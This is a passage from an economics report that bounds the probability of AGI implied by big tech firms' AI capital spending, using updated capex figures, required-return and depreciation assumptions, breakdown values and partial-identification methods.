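Whether the jump has already happened is less settled than the calibration suggests. On the call, Jessica Wachter described the firms as catching up with a productivity boom that has "essentially already occurred", but she later said that a 2.7-fold increase would justify the spending and should happen by 2030. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) also puts the increase in the future, warning that productivity may have to nearly triple to keep the investment from becoming history's largest misallocation of capital.

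In the paper's model, when firms learn in 2028 that another 2.7-fold jump in productivity has a 50 percent chance of arriving the next year, their capital target rises from $1,669 billion to $2,966 billion, although productivity hasn't changed. According to the slides, some of the spending from 2024 to 2027 may reflect hopes of a future jump, which would make the jump that has already happened smaller than 2.7-fold.

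The following calculation, which is original, takes that concession to its limit. Suppose that productivity had not risen at all when the firms chose their new target, and that they wanted 2.69 times as much capital only because they thought a jump might come the next year. In the formula for *K*, *z* is then unchanged and Ω has risen from 1, so

Ω^(3/2) = 2.69

and Ω must be 2.69^(2/3), or 1.934. Replacing Ω with the bracket it stands for gives

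1 + *p* × (*M*^(2/3) − 1) = 1.934

*p* = 0.934 / (*M*^(2/3) − 1)

A bigger payoff makes up for a smaller chance, as with the two buyers who valued the same machine at 100. If the jump would be 2.69-fold, the firms must be certain that it will come. The chance they need to give it falls to 49 percent for a fivefold jump, 26 percent for a tenfold jump and 4.5 percent for a hundredfold jump.

The firms may also have thought that part of the increase had happened and part was still to come. If productivity had already risen by a factor of *J*, the condition becomes

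*p* = [(2.69/*J*)^(2/3) − 1] / (*M*^(2/3) − 1)

| Increase the firms thought had already happened (*J*) | Chance of a 2.69-fold jump next year | Chance of a fivefold jump | Chance of a tenfold jump | Chance of a hundredfold jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 49% | 26% | 4.5% |
| 1.5-fold | 51% | 25% | 13% | 2.3% |
| Twofold | 23% | 11% | 6% | 1.1% |
| 2.69-fold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row of the table is Wachter and Wachter's estimate. Every entry comes from the same capital target, required return and depreciation rate.

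The estimate also depends on the choice of target. In the top row, the chance of a tenfold jump would be 19 percent instead of 26 with a multiple of 2.22, and 53 percent with a multiple of 5.0. For individual firms, it would be 16 percent at Amazon and 64 percent at Oracle, though the gap partly reflects Amazon's warehouses.

### Why the chance lasts only a year

These probabilities can't be permanent yearly chances. If productivity grows faster on average than the rate at which investors discount the future, a firm's value is infinite and the model breaks down. At a required return of 15 percent, a permanent chance has to satisfy

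*p* × (*M* − 1) < 0.15

For a tenfold jump, this means a yearly chance below 1.7 percent, far less than the 26 percent in the table. The same conflict arises for a jump of any size. The top row requires *p* × (*M*^(2/3) − 1) to equal 0.934, and *M* is always larger than *M*^(2/3), so *p* × (*M* − 1) must be greater than 0.934 and can't be less than 0.15.

A firm could still hold such a belief for a few years. If no jump occurred, it would have to expect the same chance again each year to keep its capital at the target from 2024 to 2027. Together, four yearly chances of 26 percent give a 69 percent chance of at least one tenfold jump. Alternatively, the firms may have built up capital gradually for a single possible jump in 2028. Adding each year's spending to the old stock and deducting depreciation gives $2,162 billion of capital by the end of 2027, about 3.5 times the starting level. To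 hold that much, firms would have to believe there was a 36 percent chance of a tenfold jump in 2028.

The probability depends on only one year because firms in the model can reverse their decisions without a loss. Suppose the last unit in the running example costs 100 and the firms expect either a tenfold jump or nothing. After a year, the unit has earned about 21 without the jump or 96 with it, and in both cases the owner still has equipment worth 75. Discounted at 15 percent, the earnings and equipment together are worth 83 without the jump and 149 with it. The owner therefore risks 17 to gain 49, and the purchase breaks even when the probability of the jump is the same 26 percent.

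A loss of 17 is small for a bet on specialised chips. Without the jump, the five firms would together have far more capacity than they wanted, and they couldn't all sell it at full value. If the value of the used equipment halved from 75 to 37.5, the unit would be worth 51. The owner would then be risking 49 to gain 49, so the required probability would be about 50 percent. The table ignores this risk, so its probabilities are too low for a firm that doesn't expect to resell its machines at full value.

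### What would restrict the probability

The bottom row of the table allows a probability of zero and the top row allows a probability of one. Intermediate values of *J* and *M* give every probability in between. The $2,452 billion is therefore consistent with any probability the firms might assign to another jump, even if we accept the model and know the required return.

A lower bound requires two further assumptions: a limit on how much productivity the firms thought they had already gained, and a limit on how large the next jump could be. If they thought productivity had at most doubled, and that the next jump would be at most tenfold, they must have given that jump at least a 6 percent chance. Without the first limit, the firms could have thought the full 2.69-fold increase had already happened and expected no further jump. Without the second, they could have given the next jump an arbitrarily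 small chance, as long as they thought it would be large enough.

An upper bound on the chance of the next jump requires assuming a minimum size for it. If the jump would be at least fivefold, the chance can't be more than 49 percent, because a more confident firm would have wanted more capital. Any such upper bound holds only if the firms were free to buy more.

Economic data offer some evidence on how much of the jump has already happened. In the model, a 2.69-fold jump raises the AI sector's output by 93 percent before any new capital arrives, which would add nearly 3 percent to GDP. Economists have not found an effect of that size. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth appear small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. Furman (*The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, 2026)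 believes that a small increase is beginning but calls the signs debatable. Both make it harder to believe that the whole jump happened before 2024. But the firms may have seen gains in their own businesses that national statistics miss.

The size of the next jump is harder to limit. For comparison, Wachter and Wachter interpret Amodei's "country of geniuses" as 300 million additional workers, each producing $175,000 a year, or about $52 trillion in total. That is about 60 times their $870 billion estimate of the AI sector's output before the boom. If the firms thought that no jump had happened yet and that AGI would bring one of this size, the capital target would imply a 6.5 percent chance of AGI in the following year.

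Even this figure assumes that only AGI could make AI capital so much more productive. If the firms saw a 26 percent chance of a tenfold jump from better but narrower AI, that alone would explain the target, even if they put the chance of AGI at zero.

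## Computing and reporting the range for current AI spending

The payoff method compares what the five firms' equipment has to earn each year with what the firms could have expected it to earn, with AGI and without it. It doesn't need a model of productivity. The required earnings depend on capex, so the calculation starts there. All the bounds below are original to this report.

### What the five firms have bought

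Wachter and Wachter's yearly capex figures for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle need updating because most of the firms have since raised their plans. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports October forecasts for 2026 of about $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Soars 7% After-Hours* gives $70 billion for Oracle's fiscal year to May 2027, and Oracle's recent quarters suggest a similar amount for the year to November 2026. Using the midpoint of each range, we get a total of $800 billion for 2026.

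Oracle will also pay suppliers $20–25 billion in advance for components, which explains why CNA's *Oracle tops estimates as AI demand tempers cash-burn fears* reports a spending target of $90–95 billion. Without these payments, Oracle may not be among the five largest spenders, because *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a German investor article, puts SpaceX's 2026 capex at $85.6 billion. Oracle stays in the calculation so that the totals remain comparable.

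For 2027, Amazon says only that it will spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet that its capex will "increase significantly". The calculation uses a Bank of America estimate, cited in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), that capex by the hyperscalers could reach $1,163 billion. According to *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026), Colette Kress of the chipmaker Nvidia, which profits from such spending, expects about $1.3 trillion from the five largest. Some higher forecasts cover more companies, such as the $1.5 trillion in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, which includes four Chinese firms.

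The 2025 figure also needs a correction. Wachter and Wachter use fiscal years for Microsoft and Oracle up to 2025 and roughly calendar years from 2026, which leaves out half a year of spending at each firm. According to the quarterly figures in their appendix, Microsoft spent $49.3 billion in the missing months and Oracle spent $20.5 billion. Adding these amounts raises the 2025 total from $381 billion to $451 billion. Epoch AI's measure, which includes finance leases, is nearly $500 billion.

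### What the equipment has to earn

Equipment bought in 2024 has lost part of its value by the end of 2027. If it loses a share *δ* each year, the surviving stock is

*K* = *I*(2024) × (1 − *δ*)³ + *I*(2025) × (1 − *δ*)² + *I*(2026) × (1 − *δ*) + *I*(2027)

where *I* is each year's capex. Multiplying *K* by the user cost, which is the required return plus *δ*, gives the yearly profit that the equipment must earn before depreciation.

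| Billions of dollars | Wachter and Wachter's capex | Updated capex |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 226 | 226 |
| 2025 | 381 | 451 |
| 2026 | 755 | 800 |
| 2027 | 1,090 | 1,163 |
| Surviving stock, losing 25% a year | 1,966 | 2,112 |
| **Required yearly profit at a 15% return** | **786** | **845** |
| Surviving stock, losing 15% a year | 2,146 | 2,308 |
| **Required yearly profit at an 8% return** | **494** | **531** |

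These requirements exclude anything the firms bought before 2024. The $670 billion figure at the start of this discussion is lower than $786 billion because it is based on the capital target in Wachter and Wachter's model, about $1.67 trillion, instead of the sum of the purchases.

The return and the rate of depreciation affect the requirement about equally. Slower depreciation alone would reduce it from $845 billion to $692 billion, and a lower return alone would reduce it to $697 billion.

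Some new evidence points to slower depreciation. Alphabet says that about 65 percent of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last seven to 40. Spreading the cost evenly over those lives gives a yearly charge of 12 to 16 percent. ChannelNews' *Oracle : croissance de 30% au premier trimestre* reports that Oracle renewed or resold all the AI chip contracts that came up for renewal, at prices averaging 20 percent above the old ones. But Alphabet's managers choose the asset lives used in its accounts, and Oracle got those prices during a shortage. A firm that expected the shortage to end could still have planned for a 25 percent loss.

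The totals also include equipment that has little to do with AI. Fitzgerald attributes $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion of third-quarter capex to its cloud division, which leaves about 35 percent for the rest of the company. If that share was the same in all four years, excluding the non-cloud capex would lower the $845 billion requirement by about $78 billion. The analyst would then also have to exclude the profits from Amazon's warehouses.

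### Lower bounds for assumed profits

Write *R* for the required yearly profit, and let *v0* and *v1* now stand for yearly profits in billions of dollars instead of present values. The lower bound keeps its earlier form:

*p* ≥ (*R* − *v0*) / (*v1* − *v0*)

The profit without AGI is an average over all futures in which AGI doesn't arrive, including any in which narrower AI is very profitable. The profit with AGI includes existing profit that the equipment would protect from rivals. Because AGI could arrive partway through the equipment's life, *p* is the chance that it has arrived, averaged over the years of use.

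The profits in the next table are illustrative. For each capex estimate, the higher required profit assumes a 15 percent return and 25 percent depreciation, and the lower one assumes an 8 percent return and 15 percent depreciation.

| Profit without AGI | Profit with AGI | *R* = $786bn | *R* = $494bn | Updated, *R* = $845bn | Updated, *R* = $531bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200bn | $1tn | 73% | 37% | 81% | 41% |
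| $200bn | $2tn | 33% | 16% | 36% | 18% |
| $400bn | $2tn | 24% | 6% | 28% | 8% |
| $200bn | $10tn | 6% | 3% | 7% | 3% |
| $600bn | $10tn | 2% | 0 | 3% | 0 |

Updating the capex raises the bounds by at most 8 percentage points, while changing the assumed profits moves them from 81 percent to 3 percent. Refining the profit assumption is therefore the better way to get a more precise answer.

The earlier evidence on ordinary AI business suggests a no-AGI payoff of about 50 to 150 for every 100 of cost, or roughly $420 billion to $1.27 trillion a year against the $845 billion requirement. The rows that assume $200 billion, including the one with the most striking result, are therefore too pessimistic. At the top of the range, ordinary business more than covers the requirement, so the lower bound is zero.

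Even the low end of that range requires growth. In their latest quarters, AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure and Oracle's cloud infrastructure business had combined revenue of $117 billion, an annual rate of $469 billion. That figure includes revenue from both old and new equipment, before subtracting running costs.

The profits in the table are all averages over the whole stock, so they give valid but weak lower bounds and no upper bounds. If the last purchases earned 20 percent less than average in both cases, the 28 percent in the third row would rise to 41 percent.

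The profit with AGI has to be the sum of what the five firms each expect, which may be more than they could earn together. For example, each firm might expect to be the sole winner if AGI arrives and to earn $2 trillion a year. Their expectations would add up to $10 trillion, although together they would earn only $2 trillion. With $200 billion of profit without AGI and the updated requirement of $845 billion, the lower bound is 7 percent using the $10 trillion sum, compared with 36 percent using $2 trillion.

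### Adding one assumption at a time

A single row of that table is easy to misuse when quoted by itself, because it doesn't show how much of the answer came from assumptions. The next table follows Molinari's procedure, starting with the spending alone and adding assumptions in stages. It uses the updated capex and treats a dollar as equally valuable with and without AGI.

| Added assumption | Possible probabilities of AGI |
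|---|---|
| None. The firms spend $2.64 trillion from 2024 to 2027 | 0–100% |
| They require a return of at least 8%, expect equipment to lose at least 15% a year, and give losses at least half the weight of gains | 0–100% |
| They expect at most $10 trillion a year with AGI | 0–100% |
| They expect at most $400 billion a year without AGI | 0.7–100% |
| They give losses at least as much weight as gains | 1.4–100% |
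| They require at least 15% and expect equipment to lose at least 25% a year | 4.6–100% |
| They expect at most $2 trillion a year with AGI | 27.8–100% |
| They could have bought more, had no reason to wait, and expected further equipment to earn as much as the average. That average is at least $300 billion without AGI and $1.5 trillion with it. Their required return, depreciation rate and loss weight are exactly 15%, 25% and 1 | 27.8–45.4% |
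| They expect exactly $400 billion without AGI and $2 trillion with it | 27.8% |

The first three rows don't narrow the range of beliefs about AGI. The lower bound rises above zero only in the fourth row, and that row's assumption is hard to defend because the evidence allows ordinary profits well above the $531 billion that the equipment must earn on the mildest terms. Anyone who accepts that evidence has to stop at the third row and report a range of 0 to 100 percent. Someone who shares David Cahn's doubts about ordinary AI revenue may continue to the fourth row, but should state that the positive lower bound depends on its assumption.

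The upper bound in the second-to-last row assumes that firms were free to buy more. Alphabet's shortages count against that, as does Amy Hood's statement in October that Microsoft still had "demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026). The assumption therefore doesn't hold for at least two of the five firms.

How much an assumption seems to contribute depends on where it comes in the list. If the $400 billion limit came after the other assumptions about the lower bound, the range in every row before it would start at zero, and that limit would appear to account for the entire lower bound. An analyst should therefore also test each assumption by removing it from the full list while keeping the others. Removing the limit on ordinary profit returns the lower bound to zero, while raising the limit on AGI profit from $2 trillion to $10 trillion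 only reduces it to 4.6 percent.

### Where a claim stops following

Readers often care about one conclusion, such as "the firms must think AGI is at least 10 percent likely", more than about the whole range. For a claim like this, an analyst can report a breakdown value, the value of an assumed quantity at which the conclusion stops following. If the claimed minimum is *q*, the breakdown value for profit without AGI is

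*v0* = (*R* − *q* × *v1*) / (1 − *q*)

If *R* is $786 billion and profit with AGI is $2 trillion, the 10 percent claim fails once profit without AGI exceeds about $651 billion. With the updated requirement of $845 billion, the threshold rises to about $717 billion, or $85 for every $100 of cost. That is well inside the range of $50 to $150 that is consistent with the evidence, so the claim isn't robust.

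The econometricians Matthew Masten and Alexandre Poirier extended this idea to two assumptions at once in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2020). They start with assumptions strong enough to support a conclusion, gradually weaken both, and trace the boundary beyond which the conclusion no longer follows. Their example, on the effect of child soldiering on later wages, assumes that becoming a soldier was effectively random and that people would keep the same wage ranking whether or not they had been soldiers. Weak conclusions held even when both assumptions failed. Some stronger ones were robust to changes in the ranking but more sensitive to soldiering not being random.

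For capex, the two assumptions can be the profits with and without AGI. The boundary for the 10 percent claim is then a straight line, which passes through these points:

| Profit with AGI | Profit without AGI at which the claim fails, *R* = $845bn | Same, *R* = $531bn |
|---|---|---|
| $1tn | $828bn | $479bn |
| $2tn | $717bn | $368bn |
| $4tn | $494bn | $146bn |
| $8tn | $50bn | Fails at any profit |

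This lets two people who disagree about both profit figures check whether their disagreement changes the conclusion. If one expects $300 billion without AGI and $2 trillion with it, and the other expects $450 billion and $4 trillion, the 10 percent claim follows for both at the higher requirement but only for the first at the lower one.

A claim that the firms think AGI is more likely than not is much harder to support. With $2 trillion of profit from AGI and a requirement of $845 billion, the lower bound would be only 42 percent even if the equipment earned nothing without AGI. Because this is below 50 percent, the claim never follows and so has no breakdown value here.

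The loss weight and the required return also have breakdown values. With profits of $400 billion and $2 trillion and the $845 billion requirement, the 10 percent claim holds unless the firms' loss weight is below 0.29, which is less than the floor of 0.5 suggested earlier. The claim is more sensitive to the required return. If equipment loses 15 percent of its value a year, the claim fails once the firms accept a return below 9.3 percent, and large companies with plenty of cash might well do so.

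### Comparing firms

Ranking firms by capex relative to revenue can mislead about how strongly they believe in AGI, because customers may fund part of the spending. Meta spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter, or 54 percent of the $64.6 billion of revenue that Meta (2026) reports. Oracle spent $28.5 billion in its latest quarter, or 147 percent of revenue. CNA also reports that customer prepayments covered about $11.4 billion of Oracle's spending. Excluding that amount, Oracle's capex was 89 percent of revenue.

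Prepayments covered 40 percent of the quarter's capex, the same proportion as in the earlier example of a builder that recovers its money even if the customer goes bankrupt. Oracle's ratio may therefore reflect its contracts more than its confidence in AGI. Meta's capex, by contrast, omits some of its commitments. Fitzgerald reports that Meta will pay only 20 percent of the expected $41 billion cost of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, then lease the facilities from 2028 and 2029.

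Even when two companies' lower bounds are compared correctly, the company with the higher bound may not think AGI is more likely. Suppose a unit costs either company 100 and earns 400 with AGI. The first company has many cloud customers and expects its last unit to earn 90 without AGI, so buying it implies at least a 3.2 percent chance of AGI. The second has no cloud customers and expects its last unit to earn 40 without AGI, so buying it implies at least a 16.7 percent chance. Both companies would buy if they thought the chance was 20 percent.

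If the two companies share a belief, it must lie in both intervals, so here it is at least 16.7 percent. Now suppose the cloud company freely declines another unit that would earn 85 without AGI or 390 with it, which implies that the company puts the chance of AGI at 4.9 percent or less. The intervals then no longer overlap, so either the companies disagree about AGI or one of the assumptions is wrong.

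In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 capex forecast by $5 billion, while Amazon kept its forecast and Meta raised the bottom of its range. According to both Fitzgerald and Chittum, Microsoft was waiting for other companies to deliver capacity, so the cut gives no upper bound and does not create a conflict like this.

Overlapping intervals are also weak evidence that firms agree, since intervals of 0 to 100 percent overlap whatever the firms believe. The industry total bounds only an average of the five firms' beliefs, weighted by how much more each would earn with AGI than without it, so it allows them to disagree. If the weights were equal, four firms at 20 percent and one at 60 percent would meet a lower bound of 28 percent, as would five firms at 28 percent.

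### Comparing years

Capex can rise while the probability needed to justify it falls. In the running example, if the loss without AGI drops from 60 to 40 and the gain with AGI stays at 300, the lower bound falls from 16.7 to 11.8 percent. The firm has less to lose, so it may buy more even if it has become less confident about AGI.

Something like this may have happened in 2026. By Fitzgerald's totals, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta raised their planned capex from a little over $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion in October. Their ordinary business also improved. Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027* reports that yearly growth rose from 82 to 103 percent at Google Cloud and from 43 to 48 percent at Azure between the second and third quarters.

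In a rough test using the updated capex, with profits of $400 billion without AGI and $2 trillion with it, raising the requirement from $786 billion to $845 billion increases the lower bound from 24 to 28 percent. But if the firms' expected profit without AGI rose by more than about $78 billion at the same time, the lower bound fell, and an observer who saw only the extra spending would wrongly conclude that it rose.

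Slower growth in capex also does not necessarily mean that firms are losing confidence. The bank UBS expects AI capex across the industry to grow by 40 percent in 2027 but by only 7 percent in 2028. Firms have to earn a return on their whole stock of equipment, however, and that stock grows whenever purchases exceed depreciation. If the five firms spent the same $1,163 billion in 2028 as in 2027 and their equipment lost 25 percent of its value a year, the stock would still grow by 30 percent, and the required profit would rise from $845 billion to about $1.1 trillion. They could cut capex to $528 billion, less than half the 2027 level, and still maintain their existing capacity.

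Changes in definition can create apparent trends. Alphabet's server share of technical spending appears to have risen from 60 percent in its plans for 2026 to 65 percent in the third quarter, but only the 65 percent figure includes networking equipment.

### Empty ranges and very narrow ones

Sometimes no probability is consistent with the assumptions. Suppose an analyst thinks the five firms' equipment would earn $200 billion a year without AGI and at most $800 billion with it, and that it has to earn $845 billion. The lower bound on the firms' probability of AGI is then 107.5 percent. Under these assumptions, even firms certain of AGI wouldn't have bought the equipment.

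This result probably means that the analyst has misjudged the firms' expectations or left out a reason to invest, such as a wish to keep up with rivals. Over-optimism doesn't explain the result, because a firm that overestimated its profits would still have expected to cover its costs.

In *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2021), Masten and Poirier suggest that when data contradict a set of assumptions, researchers should find the smallest changes to the assumptions that would remove the contradiction, then report the range of answers across all such changes. In the capex example, the analyst could raise the limit on AGI profit from $800 billion to $845 billion, or lower the required return from 15 to 12.9 percent. Both changes are small, so the contradiction isn't severe.

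But both changes leave 100 percent as the only possible probability. If the analyst raised the limit slightly further, to $850 billion, the range would be 99.2 to 100 percent. The range is narrow because the assumptions are only just consistent with the spending, but a reader who saw only this result might mistake it for strong evidence that the firms are certain of AGI.

A narrow range can also be legitimate, as in the earlier case where the payoffs of the last unit and the next were known and almost equal. Analysts can test whether a narrow range is legitimate by relaxing each assumption a little. Raising the limit on AGI profit from $850 billion to $1 trillion reduces the lower bound from 99 to 81 percent, and raising it to $2 trillion reduces it to 36 percent. A bound that falls this quickly depends mainly on where the analyst set the limit.

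### Why sampling error matters little

Studies of this kind usually report confidence intervals, as Pakes and colleagues needed to do for their estimates of cash-machine costs. In this case, the five firms are the whole group of interest, and their accounts record what they spent. A confidence interval would matter only if someone treated them as a sample of technology companies in general, and the five largest spenders would be a very poor sample.

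Measurement error has a small effect. Estimates of third-quarter capex at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are about $203 billion in *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*, $207 billion in Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) and more than $210 billion in Fitzgerald's count. They differ partly because some include finance leases. Forecast error has a somewhat larger effect. The lower bound is 28 percent if capex in 2027 is $1,163 billion, but it would be 26 percent at $1,090 billion and 31 percent at $1.3 trillion. By comparison, the bound would fall to zero if the firms expected ordinary business to earn $845 billion.

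A 95 percent confidence interval around the 28 percent would therefore be misleading, because it would include the small uncertainty about capex but not the large uncertainty about profits.

### Checking a claimed probability

Anyone who meets a claim that AI spending implies a certain probability of AGI can ask these questions:

- **What counts as AGI, and by when?** Equipment that wears out in five years can't support a claim about 2040.
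- **Whose money is at risk?** Capex may include money that customers have prepaid, and omit leases and guarantees.
- **How much profit does the equipment have to earn?** The answer should state the required return and the rate of depreciation.
- **What could the firm have expected to earn without AGI?** If that might cover the requirement, the lower bound is zero.
- **What is the most it could have expected with AGI?** This should include profit that the spending protects from rivals.
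- **Do the profits describe the average unit or the last one?** Averages can give a weak lower bound but no upper bound.
- **Could the firm have bought more?** Without evidence that it turned down capacity it could have had, there is no upper bound.
- **At what values does the claim fail?** If any of them is plausible, the spending doesn't establish the claim.
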